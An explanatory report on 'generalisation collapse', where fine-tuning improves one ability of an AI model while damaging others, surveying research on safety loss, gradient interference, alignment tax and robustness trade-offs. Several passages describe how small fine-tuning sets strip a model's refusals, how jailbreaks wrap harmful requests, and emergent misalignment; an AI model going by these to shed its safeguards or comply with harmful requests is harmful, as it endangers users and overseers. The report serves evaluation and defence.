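# Generalisation collapse in AI models and how to measure it

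## What it means for a model to gain on one test and fail on another

Generalisation collapse is a gain in an AI model's performance on one kind of test accompanied by failure on another. Developers train their models further, adapt them to particular jobs and replace them with new releases. They usually make these changes to improve something specific, such as mathematics, and then check whether that score went up. The effects on other abilities are harder to see, especially from a summary number. Suppose a laboratory scores a model on ten tests of equal weight, and after a round of training nine scores rise by 2 points while the tenth falls by 15. The total rises by 3 points and the mean by 0.3, so anyone who reads only the mean sees a slightly better model. But if the tenth test measured whether the model refuses to help with a poisoning, the model may be unfit to release.

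Averaging over more tests makes a collapse on one of them harder to see in the mean. If a model gains 2 points on ninety-nine of a hundred tests, each scored out of 100, its score on the last test could drop from 100 to 0 and the mean would still rise by almost one point.

### Axes, baselines and distributions

An evaluation axis is one property of a model that evaluators score separately, such as mathematics accuracy, refusal of harmful requests or truthfulness. An aggregate score combines many test items or axes into one number, usually their mean. Evaluators have some choice in where one axis ends and the next begins. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) discusses helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as aims for an AI assistant. It treats honesty as reducible to the other two, but lists it separately because it is important and distinct enough to deserve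 its own attention.

The target axis is the one a change was meant to improve, and every axis it was not meant to affect is off-target. Experimenters do not always state their target. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that earlier work on fine-tuning and safety used limited and seemingly random settings, and they want each experiment tied to a specific capability goal. This is a good point, because bad training can ruin any model, and a developer who sees a safety loss with no measured gain learns little about how much safety a useful change would sacrifice.

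Gains and losses are measured against a baseline, the model as it was before the change. Without a baseline, we can only report a gap between two scores. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* reports that models scored high on standard benchmarks but had close to zero accuracy on harmless variations of one simple problem, possibly because benchmark questions had leaked into their training data. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that the models ever did better on the simple problem.

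The change can be, for example, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the algorithm makes the ones that receive a high reward more likely. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during either process, and each checkpoint can serve as a baseline for later ones.

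Test data are in-distribution when they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution when they differ from them in some stated way. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of training on reasoning problems, treats problems harder than those in training as out-of-distribution, and defines the generalisation gap as in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), a study of models that call external software, treats new content in a familiar format as in-distribution and new content in a new format as out-of-distribution. Out-of-distribution scores based on such different shifts are not comparable. Such a score also does not necessarily represent performance in deployment, because the shifts there are much more diverse than those in a single test set, as Boglioni, Sgobbi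 and colleagues point out in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*.

An out-of-distribution test is easy to confuse with an off-target axis, because a model that does badly on either has failed on another test. An out-of-distribution test measures the same property on different data, such as whether a model fine-tuned on algebra can solve algebra problems in unfamiliar notation. An off-target axis is a different property, such as whether that model still refuses dangerous requests.

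### A name without a settled meaning

In published work, "generalization collapse" mostly means something narrower, a late fall in test accuracy while training accuracy stays perfect. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) uses the term this way and also calls the effect anti-grokking. It studies two small networks trained far longer than usual, one to classify handwritten digits and the other to do modular addition. Each network has only one task, and nothing improves during the fall because the training score is already at its maximum.

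The term "axis collapse" is closer to the present subject. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) coined it in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* for the interference between helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty when a model has to satisfy all three. One cause they name is training for each aim separately, which produces internal features that clash when the model has to use them together, so that learning one aim undoes another. The other is faulty routing in mixture-of-experts models, which may send a query to the wrong specialised sub-network. Their remedy combines fine-tuning with a module of experts whose routing they calibrate. The table compares their scores, in per cent, for the expert module alone and for the module plus fine-tuning.

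| Base model | Helpfulness (win rate) | Honesty (truthful and informative) | Unsafe answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 85.80 → 91.15 | 68.25 → 91.10 | 24.70 → 29.35 | 43.78 → 51.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.90 → 88.40 | 66.10 → 87.85 | 25.05 → 28.90 | 41.65 → 49.78 |
| Gemma-7B | 81.75 → 85.65 | 63.35 → 84.60 | 25.80 → 30.10 | 39.77 → 46.72 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 86.55 → 97.10 | 79.40 → 93.25 | 23.15 → 27.95 | 47.60 → 54.13 |

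The average here is helpfulness plus honesty minus the share of unsafe answers, all divided by three (a few of the printed averages differ from this formula by up to 0.7 points). It rises by at least 6.5 points for every model, even though every model gives unsafe answers more often. These published results show the same pattern as the ten-test example.

Kashyap and colleagues nevertheless report reduced unsafe rates on all four models, which is correct when the comparison is with fine-tuning alone. That left LLaMA-2-7B with 40.20% unsafe answers. The same finished model is therefore about 11 points safer or about 5 points less safe, depending on which earlier version it is compared with. The safety test has 3,021 questions, so a difference of nearly 5 points is unlikely to come from the sample of questions alone. But the table gives single figures with no spread across training runs, and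 the paper's text and tables disagree about several of the DeepSeek scores, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

*CLSGen* (2026) uses another label, "linguistic collapse", for a language model losing the ability to write while being trained as a classifier. In one experiment, the quality of the text declined from the start, and almost no usable text remained after the eleventh pass through the data. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, use the term "fine-tuning spillover". They measure it as half the expected squared difference between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, over inputs from a population the evaluator chooses. Because the difference is squared, a model that improved everywhere would also show large spillover, so the quantity measures side effects in general rather than harm.

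In this report, generalisation collapse means that a model improves on at least one axis and fails on another after the same change. Judging failure requires a threshold, which an honest evaluator sets before looking at the results. Whether 5 more unsafe answers per hundred count as failure depends on what the model is for.

Some cases are clear enough to need no threshold. *ECHO* (2026) describes training Llama-2-7B to rank lists of candidates made for a driving agent. Ranking improved, but within 504 training steps the model had taken probability away from its earlier predictions and put 89% of it on a single obscure text fragment, which almost every sample degenerated into repeating. A developer who tracked only the ranking score would have missed this collapse. The same training, run for up to six times as many steps, produced it in 14 of 17 base-model lineages.

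### Catastrophic forgetting, the alignment tax and model collapse

Catastrophic forgetting is one of three older terms for related problems. It occurs when training a network on new data severely damages knowledge and skills it acquired earlier. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). Many generalisation collapses involve forgetting, but not all do. Awasthi and colleagues cite a model that learned archaic bird names in fine-tuning and then took on a broadly nineteenth-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds. That model would fail a test of present-day knowledge, though it may have forgotten nothing.

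Forgetting can also go unnoticed within a single axis, because gains cancel out losses as in the ten-test example. If training turns forty right answers wrong and forty wrong answers right, accuracy does not change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore count the changes in each direction separately, since, as they put it, knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another.

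The alignment tax is capability lost to alignment training, the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions and safety rules. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives it as a subtraction,

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval),

where Φ is the score on a general test suite D_eval, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe the model after it. A positive value is a loss. The direction is built into the definition: safety is the target and capability pays. Generalisation collapse also takes in the reverse, where a developer trains for capability and safety gives way. Usage of this term has drifted as well. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026) the tax is that aligned models give more uniform answers. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) sets the gain on one target value against a cost across the model's whole system of values, checkpoint by checkpoint. Yuan (2026),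 in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applies the phrase to a model that handles queries about company filings, with no safety test involved.

Model collapse, a different process from generalisation collapse, is the decay of generative models that train on their own synthetic output. *Context Collapse* (2026), following Shumailov and colleagues, describes how rare events disappear first and the outputs later shrink to a narrow range that no longer reflects the original data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits the same group with the first formal treatment. By contrast, generalisation collapse can occur after a single round of fine-tuning on human-written text. According to *Position* (2025), a paper about the definitions of model collapse, researchers can disagree over whether the same results show model collapse because they define it differently,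 and the term "generalisation collapse" could lead to similar disagreements.

### What a fallen score can mean

When a model's score drops on an off-target axis, the model may have lost an ability. Or it may still have the ability but no longer show it by default, its answers may have changed in a way that the scoring handles badly, or the drop may be noise.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference between a lost ability and a hidden one in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, which scored 100% on a test of resistance to harmful requests, on ten examples that redefined its identity as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score fell to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score returned to about 99%.

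A more controlled experiment is evidence against the general explanation that a model recovers a lost behaviour, such as refusing, just by learning it a second time. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on a new set of people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. Yet even at the end of training on the new people, briefly retraining the model on half of the old questions brought its accuracy on the other half to 96%. The retraining could not have supplied those answers, so the model must have kept the facts even though it had stopped giving them when asked.

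The distinction between a hidden ability and a lost one may matter very little to a user. A model that complies with harmful requests by default has failed its safety test, even if it would be easy to repair. Developers need the distinction to decide what to do next, since a few examples may bring back a hidden ability, while a lost one has to be learned again. Both can also happen in one training run. Palit and colleagues tracked a model's recall of old facts while it trained only on new ones. Recall collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly and permanently declined. An evaluator who measures accuracy only once cannot tell whether the ability is hidden or being lost.

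A strict scorer can make a model appear to collapse when only the style of its answers has changed. One of Yuan's tasks asks the model to name the section of a filing, and partway through training the model began to write section names differently, such as "1" in place of "Item 1". Average accuracy over eight training runs was 0.616 under exact matching, but 0.988 when the same outputs were scored without regard to such differences. The model did get worse at another task, sorting queries into five categories, where accuracy was 30 points lower at the end of training even under the tolerant scorer. Exact matching alone would have shown a collapse on both tasks.

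The explanation is often noise. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two programs each guess at random on questions with two options, a quarter of the questions will go from right to wrong between the first program and the second, with no difference in ability. Small tests also make scores noisier. Suppose each of the ten tests from the opening example has 100 questions, accuracy is near 70%, and the errors before and after training are independent. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The nine gains of 2 points are well within that. The fall of 15 points is more than twice the standard error, but with ten tests, chance alone would produce a fall that large on at least one of them in roughly one evaluation out of ten.

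### Coincidence and cause

If the same change to a model produces a real gain on one test and a real loss on another, that does not show that one caused the other. A new release may combine new data, a new reward and a new round of safety training, and the gain may come from one of these and the loss from another. A strict trade-off exists only on the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable models that cannot be improved on one axis without getting worse on another. Below that frontier, a model can lose an ability even when the loss was not necessary for the gain.

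Yuan trained a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The margin by which it favoured the preferred answers grew large, but sorting accuracy fell and none of the three task scores rose. Even on the task that the preference data covered, accuracy fell by 3.5 points. More than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely, but Yuan does not conclude that this suppression caused the losses. The training also included a term that held the preferred answers in place, and he ran no comparison without it. With only three tasks, he reports only that the margin and the losses occurred together.

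Intervening on the model gives better evidence. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on new facts, found that it recalled old ones less well, and then removed a single direction from each weight update. Recall of the old facts rose above that of the unedited model, with equal accuracy on the new facts. In that model, at least some of the forgetting was not necessary for learning the new facts.

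## Why improving one ability can damage another

A neural network's abilities share the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so training that improves one ability tends to change others, for better or worse. The effect depends on both how far and in which direction the parameters move, which is why Palit and colleagues could reduce forgetting by removing a single direction from each weight update.

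### Conflicting gradients

Developers train a model by lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model does a task badly. Let L_A be the loss on the target axis and L_B the loss on an off-target axis. The gradient g_A lists how fast L_A rises as each parameter increases, so training on A moves the parameters a small step against it, by −ηg_A, where η is the step size. For small steps,

change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_A)

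change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Since g_A · g_A is never negative, a small gradient step on A does not make A worse. The same step improves B if g_A · g_B is positive and damages B if it is negative. Researchers call this damage "gradient interference".

A model with one parameter θ is enough to show both effects. Suppose L_A = (θ − 1)² and L_B = θ², and a developer starts from θ = −1 and trains only on A. The gradients of L_A and L_B are 2(θ − 1) and 2θ.

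| θ | L_A | L_B | g_A · g_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both losses fall until θ reaches 0. After that, further training improves A and makes B worse, although the developer has changed neither the data nor the objective. L_B is 1 at both ends of the run, so an evaluator who tests only the first and last checkpoints would see A improve with no change in B, and would miss that B had improved and then got worse.

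The Pareto frontier in this example is the range from θ = 0 to θ = 1, where lowering either loss raises the other. The starting point isn't on it, because both losses are lower at θ = 0. A developer who stopped at θ = 0 would have the lowest possible loss on B and three quarters of the available improvement on A. Early stopping, which researchers have also tried against emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task), depends on training passing through a point like this.

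The frontier's position depends on which models are attainable. If the model had two parameters, and L_A depended only on one and L_B only on the other, both losses could be zero at once.

In a model with many parameters, the gradients of two losses can have a negative dot product before the model reaches the frontier. The gradients usually conflict only in part, so some step still lowers both losses. One way to find such a step is to scale the gradients to equal length, add them, and take a small step in the direction opposite to the sum. Each loss then falls in proportion to 1 + c, where c is the cosine similarity of the gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Both losses therefore fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

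*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that removes the part of each task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. When a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the cosine between the two gradients stayed negative throughout. Safety remained stable with this method but declined with the comparison methods. The correction can preserve most of the progress on the task. At a cosine of −0.5, a corrected step still makes 75% of the original first-order progress. However, conflict was easy to find in this case because the harmful data trained the model to do what safety training had discouraged.

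Evidence from ordinary tasks is more relevant to developers who don't want to weaken safety. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative dot product between user-task and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and corrects one of the two gradients, chosen at random, whenever they conflict. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the cosine between such gradients at each step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with gradients for mathematics, code and harmful material, and calls the conflict between safety and usefulness inherent. A negative cosine isn't enough to support that claim, because a step that improves both exists unless the cosine is −1.

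A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflict, because the dot product sums over all parameters and agreement in one part of the network can offset opposition in another. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore separately scores each attention head, a small unit that moves information between positions in the text. The score is (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for orthogonal ones and 1 for opposite ones.

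### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

The formula for L_B is a first-order approximation. In the one-parameter example, it gives a fall in L_B of 0.8 for a step with η = 0.1 from θ = −1, but the actual fall is 0.64. The 0.16 difference arises because the slope of L_B changes as θ moves (curvature). When two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero, so any change in L_B comes from higher-order effects like this one.

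*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rejects the argument that fine-tuning a large model on unrelated data should be harmless. According to that argument, if safety depends on d directions out of n, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion parameters, that is about one part in three million.

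Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics word problems raised the average harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct's answers from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct it rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, it didn't rise. The damage depends heavily on the model and the method, but fine-tuning clearly doesn't change a model's weights in random directions.

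Springer and colleagues explain the damage by three conditions that hold together. Safety depends mainly on a few directions in which small movements sharply change the model's answers. The fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component along those directions at the start. And as training proceeds, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by approximately

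−t g + (t²/2) H g,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Although g is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, Hg may not be. Movement along them then grows as t². Since the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

A model with two parameters, x and s, shows how improving one ability can damage another. The safety loss is s², the fine-tuning loss is xs − x, and both parameters start at zero. The fine-tuning gradient is initially (−1, 0), so training at first increases x and leaves s unchanged. But once x is positive, lowering s also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so s drifts to about −t²/2 after training time t. The safety loss is then about 0.000025 at t = 0.1 and 0.0004 at t = 0.2.

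The proof assumes that the starting model already gives ideal answers for every safety skill, although Springer and colleagues argue that weaker conditions suffice. It treats training as a smooth path instead of separate steps, and it covers only the beginning of that path. The bound on the safety loss also has an error term that can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. Early in training, a cubic term can outweigh one that grows as t⁴, so the fourth-power law also requires this error to be negligible.

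The most important assumption is that curvature turns the gradient towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues didn't measure this because it would take too much computation for models of this size. Instead, they measured how much the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. This overlap may be a useful warning measure, but it doesn't show how the weights got there. Using gradients from 100 safe answers, they also found evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. But if each answer contributed one gradient, at most 100 of the 4,096 directions they examined could have shown any sensitivity, so some concentration was guaranteed.

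The loss of safety is inevitable only if the three conditions hold and nobody intervenes, though Springer and colleagues describe it as structurally inevitable. In the two-parameter example, a developer could prevent it by removing the s component from every step. Springer and colleagues accept that such projections can work if the developer keeps updating them as the sensitive directions change. They object to methods that identify the directions once, before training, and then treat them as fixed.

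### Why small changes to the weights are not enough

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones, for example with a small learning rate or a penalty on weight changes. This may fail even for a linear model. Suppose the output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and a developer wants to raise the output on the input (1, 1) by 1 without changing the output on (1, 0). Adding 1 to θ₂ would do this. But gradient descent on (1, 1) adds ½ to each parameter, because both contribute equally to the error, and this raises the output on (1, 0) by ½. It is the smallest weight change that raises the output on (1, 1) by 1, with a length of about 0.71 compared with 1 for changing θ₂ alone, so staying closer to the original weights makes the side effect worse in this example.

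Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version, a lower bound on spillover, their squared measure of side effects on an evaluation population. Leaving out a scaling factor, the bound is

spillover ≥ c (γ‖r‖/σ)²,

where c is a constant and ‖r‖ is the size of the error that fine-tuning has to correct. The quantity σ is the most that outputs on the fine-tuning examples can change per unit of movement in the weights. Correcting the error therefore requires a movement of at least roughly ‖r‖/σ. Nearly all of this movement lies in the directions given by the gradients of the outputs on those examples. The overlap γ is the least that outputs on the evaluation population change, on average, per unit of movement in any of these directions. If γ is above zero, fitting the examples must change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A strong enough penalty on movement would reduce the change, but only by leaving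 part of the error uncorrected.

The theorem applies when gradient descent on squared error continues until the model fits a few examples exactly, and the weights move so little that the outputs change almost linearly with them. It becomes weaker with more examples, because γ is then a minimum over more directions. Developers usually train language models with a different loss and often use thousands of examples, so the theorem doesn't directly cover much of that training.

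The supporting experiments are small and synthetic. In one, Awasthi and colleagues trained a model with a single attention layer on 80-dimensional inputs, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on distance from the starting weights. The penalty made the weights move much less, but large overlap still produced large spillover. They present their result as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, but say that confirming it would take a more detailed study of real language models.

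The spillover bound depends on overlap at the start of fine-tuning, but the curvature argument applies when there is almost none. A developer who finds little overlap has therefore ruled out only the first way that fine-tuning could damage another ability.

### Lost abilities and moved thresholds

A model can also do worse on a test while distinguishing the cases as well as before. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those that score above a threshold t. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two regardless of the threshold.

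| Model | t | Mean harmful score | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| Lower threshold | 0.5 | 2 | 93% | 31% | 92% |
| Higher threshold | 1.5 | 2 | 69% | 7% | 92% |
| Weaker discrimination | 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 makes the model look safer on a test of harmful requests and less helpful on a test of harmless ones, although its ability to tell the two apart has not changed. The models in the bottom two rows refuse the same share of harmful requests, but only one has become worse at recognising danger, and an evaluator must also test them on harmless requests to find out which.

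If the scores stay fixed, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Training that separates the two groups of scores better can reduce both. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* computes its safety gradient only from harmful prompts, deliberately leaving out harmless instructions. A step along such a gradient may make the model refuse more prompts of every kind, so any conflict between this gradient and general usefulness could partly reflect a moving threshold. However, language models have no explicit danger score or threshold, and training can change both how readily a model refuses and how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones.

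### The dispute over robustness and accuracy

Researchers have debated in detail whether improving one ability of an image classifier must damage another. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when each image is altered in the most damaging way allowed within a set size limit. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, can raise robust accuracy but usually lowers standard accuracy.

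In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which accuracy unavoidably conflicts with robustness to adversarial changes. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Another d features are weak, each following a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η times the label. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can give the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label, which reduces accuracy based on their average to below 1%.

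A cleverer classifier can't avoid the problem. After the attack, an example with a correct strong feature looks just like an ordinary example of the other label with a misleading strong feature, so any classifier that labels the ordinary example correctly gets the attacked one wrong. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as misleading ones, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the standard error rate, or p/(1 − p) times in general. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data wouldn't help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

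Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that common image datasets don't have this structure. They measured the distance between images of different classes by the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes pixels by at most 0.031. Three other datasets also had gaps more than twice the attack size, after the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

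If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to alterations smaller than r. An altered image is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other. This result doesn't apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues built, because the task uses normal distributions, which have no outer limit, so examples with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close together.

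Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, whereas their theorem concerns every image that could occur. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the classifier, which is the harder problem. In their experiments, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 93.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the most robust method they tried gave 84.5% and 48.6%. They blamed current training methods, partly because the robust models did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the most robust method's scores to 84.7% and 52.3%, so the earlier model had not been on the Pareto frontier. With two other robust methods, dropout raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

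Later theory supports distinguishing whether a good classifier exists from whether training can find it. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) analyse linear regression problems in which adversarial training can increase standard error even though some predictor has zero standard and robust error. For any dataset size, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for real images, but argued that ordinary models might still depend on fragile features and would lose accuracy when robust training made those features unusable.

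The loss has persisted in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained image classifiers published up to 2024 with ordinary models. For the 90 classifiers where a published result existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, adversarial training was associated with standard accuracy 4.0 to 14.0 points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. Perfect robustness may not be the right target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, so a classifier that kept those labels would disagree with people.

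Theory therefore shows that a trade-off between abilities is possible, and that it is unavoidable under particular assumptions about the data, the model and the training method. To prove that a developer could not have improved one ability without damaging another, one would have to rule out every attainable model that makes the same gain without the damage. Finding a single such model would refute the claim, and looking for one requires experiments.

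## Experiments that fine-tune a model and test it on several axes

In the basic experiment, researchers fine-tune a copy of a model and give the original and the copy the same tests. The two models differ only in the fine-tuning, so any difference in results beyond noise must come from it. To find out which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, researchers need a control, usually another copy whose training differs only in the part being tested.

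### Changing the training objective

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) varied the training objective (the quantity that training minimises) to see whether it affects how much safety a model loses while learning harmless material. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice, and repeated some of the work on four other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

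They scored task performance, resistance to jailbreaks and persona. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, for example by telling it to play an unrestricted assistant. The attack success rate is how often jailbreaks succeed, as scored by a fixed classifier. For persona, they measured how likely the model was to give answers typical of a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person. The table shows the attack success rate for each of the six objectives after training Llama on GSM8K, averaged over training runs of different lengths, with 95% confidence intervals.

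| Objective | How it trains the model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the answers in the data more likely | 8.5 ± 1.2 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning with a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt | 9.5 ± 1.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | Supervised fine-tuning in which about half of the prompts openly request some bad behaviour | 10.1 ± 1.4 |
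| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities | 11.5 ± 1.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one | 9.1 ± 1.3 |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Combines supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer with a comparison like DPO's | 6.8 ± 1.0 |

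DPO and ORPO constrain the model differently. Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. As Vennemeyer and colleagues write the losses, DPO minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. This loss depends only on Δ, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, Δ rises from 0 to 3.9, although the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. ORPO also includes the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer, which would rise by 0.69 in this case.

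After short runs of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments), resistance to jailbreaks was about the same under every training objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that in longer runs, attack success rose most steeply with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and ended lowest with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with 9.3% attack success, and ORPO reached 60.0% with 8.7%. ORPO's accuracy was thus 13.5 points lower, while its attack success was only 0.6 points lower, which may not be a real difference.

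The averages in the table don't fit the claimed ranking well. KL regularisation has the highest attack success and supervised fine-tuning the second lowest. The averages include short runs, so they don't contradict a claim about long ones, but they do count against the paper's statement that inoculation prompting consistently reduces vulnerability. Only GSM8K shows a clear difference between objectives. On each of the other three datasets, the six averages lie within 1.6 points of one another, with confidence intervals of about ±1.8.

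The training data also differed along with the objective, because the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones. Training against those answers may be why the ORPO model resisted jailbreaks better. But the DPO model had similar training and reportedly became about as vulnerable as the one given supervised fine-tuning, so the unsafe answers are probably not the whole explanation. An ORPO run without them would help show how much they contributed.

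After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, undesirable persona traits had clearly increased under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but any increase under ORPO or KL regularisation was not statistically significant. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed stable, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in persona.

### Reasoning lost in safety training

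The safety tax is an alignment tax on a model's reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it in s1.1-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on one of three safety datasets, each with about 1,000 examples. Reasoning training can weaken safety, and before this fine-tuning the model gave safe responses to only 38.3% of harmful prompts on average. They then tested reasoning on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and safety on three sets of harmful prompts.

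They suspected that the tax arose because other models had written the reasoning in these datasets. So they had s1.1-7B restate each piece of reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original wherever the restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of following them. All other training settings stayed the same. The table gives average scores in per cent.

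| Training data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, restated data | Safety, original data | Safety, restated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With the original DirectRefusal data, the model gained 61 points in safety and lost 39 in reasoning. Restating the data recovered 77% of the lost reasoning for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, leaving losses of 9 to 16 points. When a larger, 32-billion-parameter model was trained on DirectRefusal, its reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the restated data.

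Xie and colleagues also varied the share of restated examples within a fixed total of 600. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were restated to 66.4% when all were. Because they controlled this share directly, the result is good evidence that restating examples protects reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how, because restating fixed, very short reasoning may also change its length and variety.

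The paper's other evidence for the mechanism is that models whose answers differed more from the original model's also reasoned worse. But the paper measured this difference on mathematics problems after training. A memorised refusal to a mathematics problem is both different from the original model's answer and wrong, so the correlation would appear whatever had caused the damage.

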